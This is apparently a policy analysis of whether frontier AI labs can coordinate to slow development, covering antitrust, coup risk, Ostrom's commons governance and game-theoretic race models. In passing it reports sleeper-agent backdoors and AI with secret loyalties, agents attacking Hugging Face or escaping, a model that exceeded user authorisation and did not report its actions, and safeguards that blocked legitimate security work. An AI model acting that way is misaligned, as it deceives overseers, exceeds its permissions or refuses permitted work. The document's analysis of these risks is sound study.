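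Critics are most suspicious of agreements among the labs. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, so that they could slow down together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, several current and former antitrust officials agree that labs can cooperate on safety under existing law. One model is a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity, in which competitors share the signs of an attack and the defences against it, but keep prices, output and business plans to themselves. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*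 reports that OpenAI said in September that its safety talks with the other two labs needed no waiver.

An article in Lawfare answers that cautious companies will avoid useful cooperation if they suspect that enforcers might object, so Congress should at least clarify the law. Both sides can be right, depending on what the labs discuss. Sharing a warning about a dangerous behaviour resembles the 2014 model, but a promise to train more slowly could count as an agreement to restrict output, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns. If a government sets the speed, labs don't need to make such a promise, which weakens the case for an exemption but gives the government more power.

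### Power without accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger of that power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like the rulers in Ball's account, people who plot a coup have always needed helpers who could refuse, and AI could replace those helpers. Davidson and his colleagues are particularly worried about AI workers that are loyal to an institution's leaders instead of its rules, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with sole access to abilities such as hacking, strategy or weapons design.

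80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, a summary of the argument, describes how power could be seized by people inside an AI lab, who need not work for a government, as well as by a military commander or an elected leader. A model's secret loyalty to such people would be hard to find. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model can behave well until it meets a hidden trigger, and that standard safety training can fail to remove the trigger. They planted the triggers deliberately to test this, so the experiment is not evidence that anyone has secretly planted one in a model.

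A single national project would make such a plot easier, because the conspirators would have to corrupt only one system and no outside developer would have a model strong enough to expose it. A rival's model was useful after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack because their safeguards blocked cybersecurity work, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model.

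Davidson and his colleagues still support common rules. They want developers and governments to forbid AI systems from helping with coups, let outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful abilities among several institutions. Such rules constrain the people at the top, and a lab would be foolish to adopt them alone if its rivals were free to sell a government more obedient AI soldiers.

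The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue more generally for several powers over one. They suppose that each superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be friendly, and humanity may survive as part of a coalition, as small states do. They make an exception for a world of constant war among AIs, in which people could die as bystanders.

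The strength of this argument depends on how many friendly AIs humanity needs. If ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of being friendly, the chance of at least one friendly AI is 65%, of at least two 26%, and of at least three 7%. Several powers are therefore safer than one (which has a 10% chance) if two friendly AIs are enough, and more dangerous if humanity needs three. The advantage also depends on the AIs' independence. If all the labs use the same training method and it fails, all ten AIs will be unfriendly.

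A balance among AIs must also survive its first weeks. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leading AI needs a time *A* to prepare an attack that would disable its rival. The rival starts later by a lag *L* and needs a time *D* to build a defence. The leader ends up alone if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

With a lag of 60 days and a defence that takes three, the balance survives only if an attack takes more than 63 days. The model is pessimistic because it assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can and that the two sides cannot strike a bargain. It is still awkward for people who oppose coordination because they want many powers, since a rule that slows the leaders while others catch up shortens the lag and helps to preserve a balance. A race that one lab wins by a wide margin destroys that balance. For the same reason, Amodei's plan to lengthen the American lead over China conflicts with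 any wish for a balance between the two countries.

Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, weakly leans towards the view that a close race would not produce a single winner. If training a successor takes three to six months, a lab a few months ahead completes only one or two rounds of self-improvement before its rivals start their own. But he shares Bostrom's fear that competition could favour minds that put all their resources into growth, even if every AI started out friendly.

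A bid for sole control can be dangerous before it succeeds, because rivals with nuclear weapons might attack first. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* makes this point and adds that a contest to lead a single organisation tends to favour ruthless people. But it also grants that spreading AI widely could let many more people launch devastating biological or computer attacks.

Some proposals would keep a coordinator but divide its power. In *Locked Down*, Leicht wants to split authority over dangerous AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside organisations. Others would limit the coordinator's discretion. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concludes that a regime that judged each company's risk would be ideal if officials ran it well, but would withstand malicious or incompetent officials less well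 than simpler designs. Lifland prefers a cap on computing power, which gives officials less discretion to abuse but treats careful and careless labs alike.

### Mistakes that nobody can compare

Stigler noticed that political decisions, unlike purchases, apply to everyone. Travellers who take the train today can fly next week, and their neighbours can fly today. But if the public votes on which of the two to subsidise, everyone lives with the result. Market economists such as Hayek think a great deal of knowledge is lost this way, because people learn what works by watching others make different choices.

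Drug regulators in different countries can find mistakes in their rules by comparing results, which a single world agency could not do. West German companies began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and many countries followed. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug agency, held up approval because she found the evidence of safety too thin. The United States avoided almost all of the thousands of birth defects that followed elsewhere, which showed that other countries' rules were too loose. Congress then made approval stricter. About a decade later the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many useful drugs had reached British patients years earlier, so the American rules were probably too strict.

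Regulators also have their own reasons to prefer simple, uniform rules. Yandle observed that such rules are easier to enforce and leave regulators fewer decisions to get wrong. American regulators once required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a plant-wide target would have achieved the same reduction at far lower cost. An AI agency under pressure might likewise set the same waiting period for every model, regardless of its capabilities.

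Beren argues that comparison also helps with alignment. When many AIs exist, researchers who get the first one wrong can learn from it and do better with the second, but they would have to get a single all-powerful AI right the first time. He thinks alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed if asked to make GPT-4 safe without having seen any earlier system like it. People later managed it reasonably well by trial and error.

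Comparing the results of different rules is much less helpful when disasters are rare. If a 30-day wait between models left each lab with a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a 90-day wait halved that chance, five labs would have a 61% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe under the short wait and a 78% chance under the long one. Ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about which rule was right, and waiting for a catastrophe to find out would be intolerable. Comparing smaller failures, such as escapes from test environments, would teach more, provided that labs report them honestly and these failures share causes with the larger ones.

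These objections apply unequally to the plans for coordination. The cartel objection applies to any common rule that established labs help to write, and most of all to a private pact. A single commercial developer would be worse still, since its customers would have nowhere else to go. The fear of a coup applies mainly to a single developer or a world authority with its own powerful AI. Plotters would gain much less by seizing an agency that can only block models, though such an agency can still punish a company it dislikes, as some observers suspected when the government cut off Fable 5. A national rule also allows comparison with other countries, and labs can differ in everything the rule doesn't cover. There would be no other methods to compare with a single developer's, and no other rules to compare with a world authority's.

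### Governing without a centre

If both an unrestrained race and a single authority are dangerous, one alternative is what the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues called a polycentric arrangement, in which many formally independent bodies make decisions and take account of one another. Ostrom spent her career studying such arrangements. In one of her first cases, cities and companies near Los Angeles had pumped so much groundwater that seawater began to seep into the basin. These competitors met in a private association, sued one another, agreed to pump less, and obtained a special public district to help refill the basin, under the scrutiny of courts and voters.

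Ostrom also tested the idea in an experiment with James Walker and Roy Gardner, reported in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). Students in groups of eight could each invest tokens in a shared resource that paid less as the group invested more. Groups that could not talk over-invested and gained only about a fifth of the possible yield. Groups that could talk before every round gained almost three-quarters, and groups that talked once and then chose their own system of fines gained about 90%, even after paying for the fines. Under standard game theory, non-binding talk should have made no difference. This is encouraging for heads of AI labs who want to hold talks, but the students could see that over-investment had cost them money, while an AI lab that takes a risk without an accident sees no loss.

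In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and found eight conditions that the lasting systems tended to meet. She did not claim that these conditions fit every resource. Frontier AI meets some of them, and its small number of competitors also makes negotiation easier.

Lasting systems for sharing a resource have clear boundaries, so everyone knows who may use it. Frontier AI has a rough boundary, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. But that boundary doesn't keep others out, since anyone can download an open model and build on it, Chinese labs learn from American ones, and companies now months behind could reach today's frontier soon. A pact among the leaders would leave out the developers that The American Conservative regards as their real long-term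 rivals.

Ostrom's villagers also shared costs roughly in proportion to benefits, and most people affected by a rule could help change it. AI differs most from a fishery on this second condition. Fishermen who overfish ruin their own livelihood, so an agreement that is good for them tends to be good for the lake. Labs that take risks endanger people who have no say in the labs' decisions, so an agreement could suit every lab and still leave the public exposed. Voters or their representatives would have to take part to meet the condition.

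The same difference weakens monitoring. In Ostrom's cases the monitors were users or answered to them, which worked because users suffered when somebody cheated. Evaluators who answer to the labs would depend on the parties they are meant to check. Karpf expects evaluators with desks at Anthropic either to seek better-paid jobs there or to find themselves outmatched, and he points out that bank supervisors are effective because the government appoints them and can impose heavy fines. The American Conservative objects that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Neither critic shows that an evaluator has hidden anything. But labs need a monitor they all trust, because they cannot see into a rival's data centre as easily as farmers on a canal can watch one another.

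AI development has almost no graduated sanctions. In the systems Ostrom studied, a first offence brought a small penalty and repeated offences larger ones. The labs have no agreed way to penalise one another, and when the American government acted against Fable 5, it went straight to an order that shut the model down worldwide. Mild first penalties also suit offences that do little damage. A village can forgive a farmer who once takes too much water, but a lab that secretly let AI build several generations of successors might be beyond punishment by the time anyone noticed.

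Users also need a cheap way to settle disputes and a government that lets them make their own rules. American labs can use the ordinary courts, but these are slow, and the antitrust dispute is partly about how far the government should let labs make their own rules. The officials who doubt the need for an exemption would let labs discuss safety but not agree among themselves to limit output. That seems sensible, since the labs know most about the dangers but the public bears most of the risk.

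Large resources also need layers of government, with small groups running what they can and wider bodies handling the rest. These layers can be organised differently. In Ostrom's studies of American police, large central departments never outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods, but areas did better when only a few providers ran services such as crime laboratories and radio communication. For AI, this suggests having many developers with different methods, a few strong testing bodies, and a national agency able to impose penalties, though no such layer exists above the American and Chinese governments.

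## Does fear of a shared disaster slow rival developers?

An AI disaster large enough to end the industry would ruin the lab that caused it along with all its rivals, so every lab has a selfish reason to slow down. If labs fear such a disaster enough, they might do so without a regulator or a treaty.

Some lab leaders have said they would like to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why people who want the same thing should find it hard to coordinate. They and several other researchers have tried to answer with mathematical models, most published in 2026.

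### Teams that choose once

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote the first of these models. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum *m*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster equally bad for everybody. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At 0 they are just as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed themselves, and at 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

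Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/*m*. Winning, instead of losing to a rival whose AI works, is worth *e* to the team, and the AI works with probability *s*, so the team gains *x* × *s* × *e*/*m*. It also loses *x*/*n*, because its extra carelessness matters only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss are equal when

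*s* = *m*/(*e* × *n*),

and the teams take every precaution if this comes to 1 or more.

In this model, fear of a shared disaster can be enough to make teams choose complete safety, but only if their enmity is low, meaning they don't much mind each other's success. With a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. If the two teams' enmity is only 0.5, they choose complete safety.

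If the two teams in the example learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to make up for it, and a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. This result may not count against proposals to let outsiders look inside the labs, because the teams in the example choose their precautions once, without seeing what anyone else has chosen, so they can't reward a rival for being careful or retaliate against one who isn't.

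### Two labs that can respond to each other

Real labs repeatedly decide how fast to go. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), published in September 2026 soon after Amodei's first essay, models two labs that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which stands for the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The labs are in no danger while both stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, both face a hazard, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster ends both labs' profits for good, whichever lab caused it.

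Until then, a lab's profit rises with its own capability at a rate *a* and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate *b*. If both labs start level with the threshold, they can pace, which means rising along with it at speed *g*, or they can race at full speed. Let *r* be the rate at which they discount future profits and *h* the hazard above the threshold, which for simplicity stays constant. As a multiple of a lab's current yearly profit, the two courses are worth

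pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*))

racing: 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*).

Both formulas divide 1 by the discount rate minus the growth rate, as for any steadily growing income. Profits grow faster when the labs race, but the hazard works like an extra discount rate, because next year's profit arrives only if there has been no disaster. Pacing is worth more to both labs when

*h* > (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

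The right-hand side is the profit growth the labs give up by pacing. If the hazard rises as they get further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

If safety moves at half the labs' top speed (*g* = 0.5), *a* − *b* is 0.2 and the discount rate is 0.25 a year, the cutoff is 0.10. Pacing is worth 1/0.15, or 6.7 years of current profit. At a hazard of 0.15, racing is worth only 5 years of profit, so both labs would rather pace. At a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 10, and both labs would refuse a contract to pace even if a court could enforce it, although racing at that hazard carries a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. They accept that chance because, in this model, they would lose only their own profits in a disaster.

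### Why wanting to pace is not enough

Even at a hazard of 0.15, where both labs prefer pacing, it doesn't follow that they will pace. Let *a* be 0.4 and *b* be 0.2, and imagine for a moment that each lab had to choose one speed for ever. If Lab A paced and Lab B raced, Lab B would push the frontier above the threshold, so Lab A would face the same hazard as before while its profits stood still, and would be worth 2.5. Lab B's profits would grow by 30% a year, which would make it worth 10:

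| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 6.7, 6.7 | 2.5, 10 |
| **Lab A races** | 10, 2.5 | 5, 5 |

This would be a prisoner's dilemma if each lab had to stick to one speed, but the labs in the model can respond to each other. If Lab B sees Lab A speed up and does the same, Lab A never gets the lead that would have earned it 10. It gets 5, less than the 6.7 it would have got by continuing to pace. The ability to see and answer a rival therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which pacing and racing are both equilibria. Racing remains one because a lab that slows down while its rival keeps racing does worse than if it had raced too.

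Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, and the border between the upper two is at (1 − *g*)*a*, which is 0.20 in the example:

- Below a hazard of 0.10, the labs race, and no equilibrium has them pacing for ever.
- Between 0.10 and 0.20, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 0.20, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

When the hazard is above 0.20, racing is not always a lab's best choice, even against a rival who never slows down. A lab with a small lead decides by itself how far the frontier goes beyond the threshold, so it can remove the danger for a while by holding back until its rival catches up. At such a high hazard, that period of safety is worth more to the lab than the lead it gives up.

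Assurance therefore matters most in the middle region, where labs want to pace but may race because each expects the other to. In the low region, both labs prefer to race, so embedded evaluators would only confirm to each that its rival was racing. Slowing them down would require someone who takes outsiders' losses into account.

A lab that slows down first may not lose much. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle region, a lab with a small lead slows down, lets its rival catch up and, when the rival keeps racing, gives up and races too. It ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. This gives some support to David Sacks's view that companies that want to slow down should just do it, though the lab still loses by trying.

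Labs are less likely to pace if they face the choice late. If they are already above the threshold, they have to stop completely until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. At a hazard of 0.15 in the worked example, waiting is worthwhile only if it takes about 15 months or less. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, both labs keep racing indefinitely, even though each would have paced if the choice had come earlier.

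### Secrets and distrust

Labs do not see everything their rivals do, since the best models stay inside the company for months before release. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay before a lab's new capabilities become visible. A lab can then speed up in secret and build a lead, which it keeps even after its rival notices and starts racing. In their worked example, labs can never sustain pacing at a hazard below 0.10, and above 0.20 they can sustain it whatever the delay. Between those values, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough, up to about eight months at a hazard of 0.11 and about four years at 0.15. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs may gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, and they mention embedded evaluators from METR as a way to do it.

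In the version with secrets, a hidden model produces neither profit nor danger until its lab releases it. If hidden models are also dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests, a lab that races in secret endangers its rival before the rival has any reason to respond.

In their July paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and ask how far two labs go before they stop. If each lab sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends, because a lab that stops knows that its rival will notice and, beyond a certain point, will also want to stop. That point can still be very dangerous. In one of their illustrations, a lab that did not have to compete for market share would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, while two evenly matched labs might not stop until it reached 0.8. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are also equilibria in which neither lab ever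 stops and disaster is certain.

They then suppose that each lab suspects its rival of being a fanatic who will never stop. When the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and when it is weak, two reasonable labs are very unlikely to race forever. Faster news of a rival's stop can even do harm when suspicion is moderate. Each lab would like to stop second, and it loses less by waiting for its rival to go first if it knows it will soon hear that the rival has stopped.

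In this model, a sane rival who sincerely sees no danger acts like the fanatic and will not stop.

These results also explain the disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues about whether information helps. In their model, teams learn how capable everyone is, which makes them more desperate. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, labs learn what their rivals are doing and can still respond, which mostly helps. An evaluator inside a lab would probably reveal some of both kinds of information. The case for evaluators is therefore stronger if they tell rivals whether a lab is keeping to its speed but reveal little about how good its models are.

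### How much faster labs go than they would agree to

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the gap between racing and a common rule. In the model, three labs divide their computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. They race from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize against that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. Slower development gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also exposes labs to the risks of each level for longer.

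Gan compares racing with a common rule that sets the same share of research for all three labs at the level that is best for them jointly. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule the same stretch takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 6%:

| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
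| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The common rule nearly stops research. The labs still reach the end in under six years because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, which gives them almost 3,000 times as much by then. Investors might not pay for that growth if the labs had nearly stopped improving their models. The row with a limited delay is closer to current proposals. Amodei, for example, hopes to gain a year or two. In that row, the delay is at most 12 months, and the best common rule still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

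Racing labs move fast because they accept a month's delay only if it greatly reduces the danger. Under a common rule, labs accept another month if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, which is the monthly discount rate. When three labs race, each bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so a month's delay must cut the hazard by three times as much, or 0.75%. Delay also lowers a racing lab's chance of winning the prize, which raises the required cut by another 7.5 percentage points. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the cut required under the common rule.

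The share of the excess speed caused by the contest for the prize depends on whether the contest ends before or after labs stop ignoring part of the danger they create. If speed no longer helped a lab win, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first began to count all the danger its own research adds, the chance would fall to 33%, and ending the contest after that would close only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed.

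Gan makes clear that all of these numbers rest on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75% are the AI Futures Project's judgements, taken from a worked example. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets the reward for a head start at the level that would make them do so. Discounting and the shared danger account for only 0.75% of the 8.3%, so the contest had to account for the rest, and its large role is partly a product of the method. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of only 5% to 10%. At levels that low, the labs in the model would put more than half of their computing power into research even if there were no prize to win.

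The comparisons between policies depend less on the exact inputs. If one lab alone cuts its research to the common rule's level, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit achieves when it binds every lab. If one lab slows down only slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is large compared with the rest of what the labs stand to lose, but speed up when it is small.

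In Gan's model, requiring more safety research helps much less than also setting the labs' speed. If all three labs spent 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would feel safer and spend the other 75% on capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set their speed. Gan applies this to the White House's voluntary safety accord, which does not set the labs' speed. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about safety research. In their model, faster safety progress favours pacing because labs that keep to the threshold can then grow almost as fast as labs that race. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked example, the lower cutoff would drop from 0.10 to 0.04, and a hazard of 0.05 would make pacing worthwhile. The results differ because labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model can coordinate on a new speed by watching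 each other, which they cannot do in Gan's, where each picks one fixed research share.

Gan's most surprising result is that open publication would slow the labs to the pace of the common rule. If every lab published its findings about capabilities at once, no lab could get ahead, so there would be no prize to race for. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each lab would bear the full danger of its own work. This could lend some support to Kokotajlo and colleagues' Plan A, which would make AI research public. In practice, a lab could publish late or withhold its best ideas, and either would revive some of the race. Gan also leaves out foreign labs, which would read whatever American labs published.

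### More labs, more speed

In Gan's model, labs race harder as their number grows. Two labs would spend 11% of their computing power on research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five would spend as much as they could and face an 81% chance. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first to artificial general intelligence, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows them down. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its own into speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

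They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms race even though they expect to end up worse off if they reach the goal. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

A lab that fears a disaster can still rationally join the race, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the lab's rivals have a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which would be a loss of 100 for the lab. If the lab stays out, its expected loss is 30. If it joins, it raises the chance of disaster to 32% but gets a one-in-four chance of winning 20 if there is no disaster. Its expected loss is then 32 − 3.4, or 28.6, so it joins. The possible loss of 100 hardly deters the lab because it faces most of that risk even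 if it stays out.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions under which this happens a "suicide region". It proposes private liability as a remedy, since a lab can avoid a penalty for its own misconduct by behaving well. In the example above, any expected penalty larger than 1.4 would keep the lab out. As Gabriel Weil proposed, courts could charge the penalty after smaller accidents, before a disaster leaves the lab unable to pay.

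The suicide region exists because the lab cannot affect what its rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two labs, the shared loss can restrain both, since each knows that slowing down may lead the other to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down, and that a cautious public AI project could have the same effect on private firms.

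Their results complicate two popular policies. Corrigan wants a more competitive AI market, but in these models additional competitors make the race more dangerous. Limits on computing power do not always help. More resources per firm always bring AI sooner, but they also make it safer when there are few firms, because each firm can increase both its speed and its safety research. Extra resources make the outcome more dangerous only when there are many firms. None of these models includes the benefit Corrigan sees in competition, that a different kind of lab might notice a mistake all the others have missed.

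### What people do in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race that rewards unsafe choices. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

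A winner could also lose everything. The chance rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a race of average length, two players who always chose safety could expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 61 each when the maximum was 10%, 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. Even so, a player could beat an opponent who always chose safety by making a single unsafe choice.

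Both preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who had shown a dislike of gambling in a separate test were no more careful than others. Many players in every group chose unsafe development.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. Among players who were level and had just chosen safety, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who had fallen behind took more risks. That estimate is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just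 chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the estimate is reversed, with a larger lead raising the odds of an unsafe choice.

The experiment did not test fear of a shared disaster, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. It tells us more about private penalties, and the result is somewhat discouraging, since a larger penalty made no detectable difference between the two groups that the researchers set out to compare. The players' copying of each other matters more for the theoretical models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can pace themselves only because each expects the other to respond to its speed, and these players did respond to both caution and recklessness. Lab chiefs with boards, advisers and years to think may not behave like strangers in a short online game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that frontier language models made more extreme choices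 than people in the same game, which would matter if labs let AI agents make such decisions.

### The assumptions that decide the answer

The most important assumption is how dangerous the labs' leaders think racing is. The cutoff in the worked example, a hazard of 0.10 a year, corresponds to a 63% chance of disaster within ten years. A leader who puts the ten-year chance at 10%, which many people would call alarming, believes the hazard is only about 0.01 a year. Two labs whose leaders believed this would race even if they trusted each other completely. Faster-growing profits would raise the cutoff, and faster safety research would lower it.

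The leading labs also have to agree on how large the hazard is. If Lab A believes it is 0.15 and Lab B believes it is 0.05, Lab B will race whatever Lab A does, and Lab A, knowing this, will probably race as well. The speed of the industry then depends on the least worried lab that can keep up with the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh model two labs with the same beliefs, so their model doesn't cover this problem. It also leaves out the Chinese labs, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might apply to competition between the United States and China.

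What the leaders count as a loss matters just as much. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a lab loses only its future profits in a disaster, and note that labs which also cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain. The worked example can show how much easier if a lab chief also counts a disaster as a further loss worth *M* years of the lab's current profit. At a hazard of 0.05, the present value of that loss is *M*/6, so racing is worth 10 − *M*/6 and pacing is still worth 6.7. The chief prefers pacing if *M* is more than about 20. At a hazard of 0.01, *M* must be more than about 260. For a lab that earns $10 billion a year, that is $2.6 trillion, which is an enormous loss for a company but a very low value to put on the death of everyone alive. A chief who fears for people's lives should therefore want to pace at lower hazards than one who fears only for the company.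 Shareholders who can sell their shares may push the chief to count only the company's losses.

The labs in this model also know exactly where the safety threshold is and are perfectly safe below it. Today's measures of safeguards are rough, so a lab might believe it is pacing when it is already above the threshold, and its rival could not tell an honest mistake from cheating. Since the labs deter each other from cheating by threatening to race, such a misunderstanding could start the race both wanted to avoid.

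Finally, in almost all these models the only possible accident ends everything, so labs never learn from a smaller one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) instead assumes that companies can learn from an unsafe release and recover. Two companies each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. An early release reveals whether the system is safe, and if it isn't, the company can withdraw it before it does further harm. The first to release gains market share, and because the two systems are similar, each company also learns about its own system from its rival's release.

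In this model, competition can make companies too slow as well as too fast. When the technology is fairly likely to be safe, the advantage of being first can lead both companies to release too early, and this becomes more likely the more similar their systems are. When the technology is more likely to be unsafe, each may wait to learn from its rival's release, although they would do better together if both released. When it is more dangerous still, neither releases early, and the same would be true if they cooperated. Whether this model or the others describe AI better depends on whether companies can withdraw a dangerous system in time. They can usually withdraw a faulty chatbot, but not a model whose files strangers have downloaded or agents that have already escaped.

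## Have customers, investors and pledges restrained developers?

Labs held models back several times in 2026, although no law required it. These cases are evidence of self-correction only if the restraint slowed development enough to matter and customers, investors, insurers or courts helped cause it. If a lab held back only because its chief executive was worried, a different chief executive might have gone ahead.

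### What the labs held back, and what they released

Anthropic probably gave up the most. It held back its model Mythos from February to June because it considered the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws too dangerous to release to the public. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to the newsletter Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing about the company. But an unauthorised group got access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced it.

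OpenAI held back after an accident. In August, the month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack and early evidence that a coming model called Astra might have "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in OpenAI's own safety policy. The tighter security was expensive and delayed research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and the new monitoring adds about 20% to the monitored models' use of computing power.

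On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less inclined than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks. But it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or tell them what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that OpenAI cancelled the release just before its developer conference, where it has presented new products in the past.

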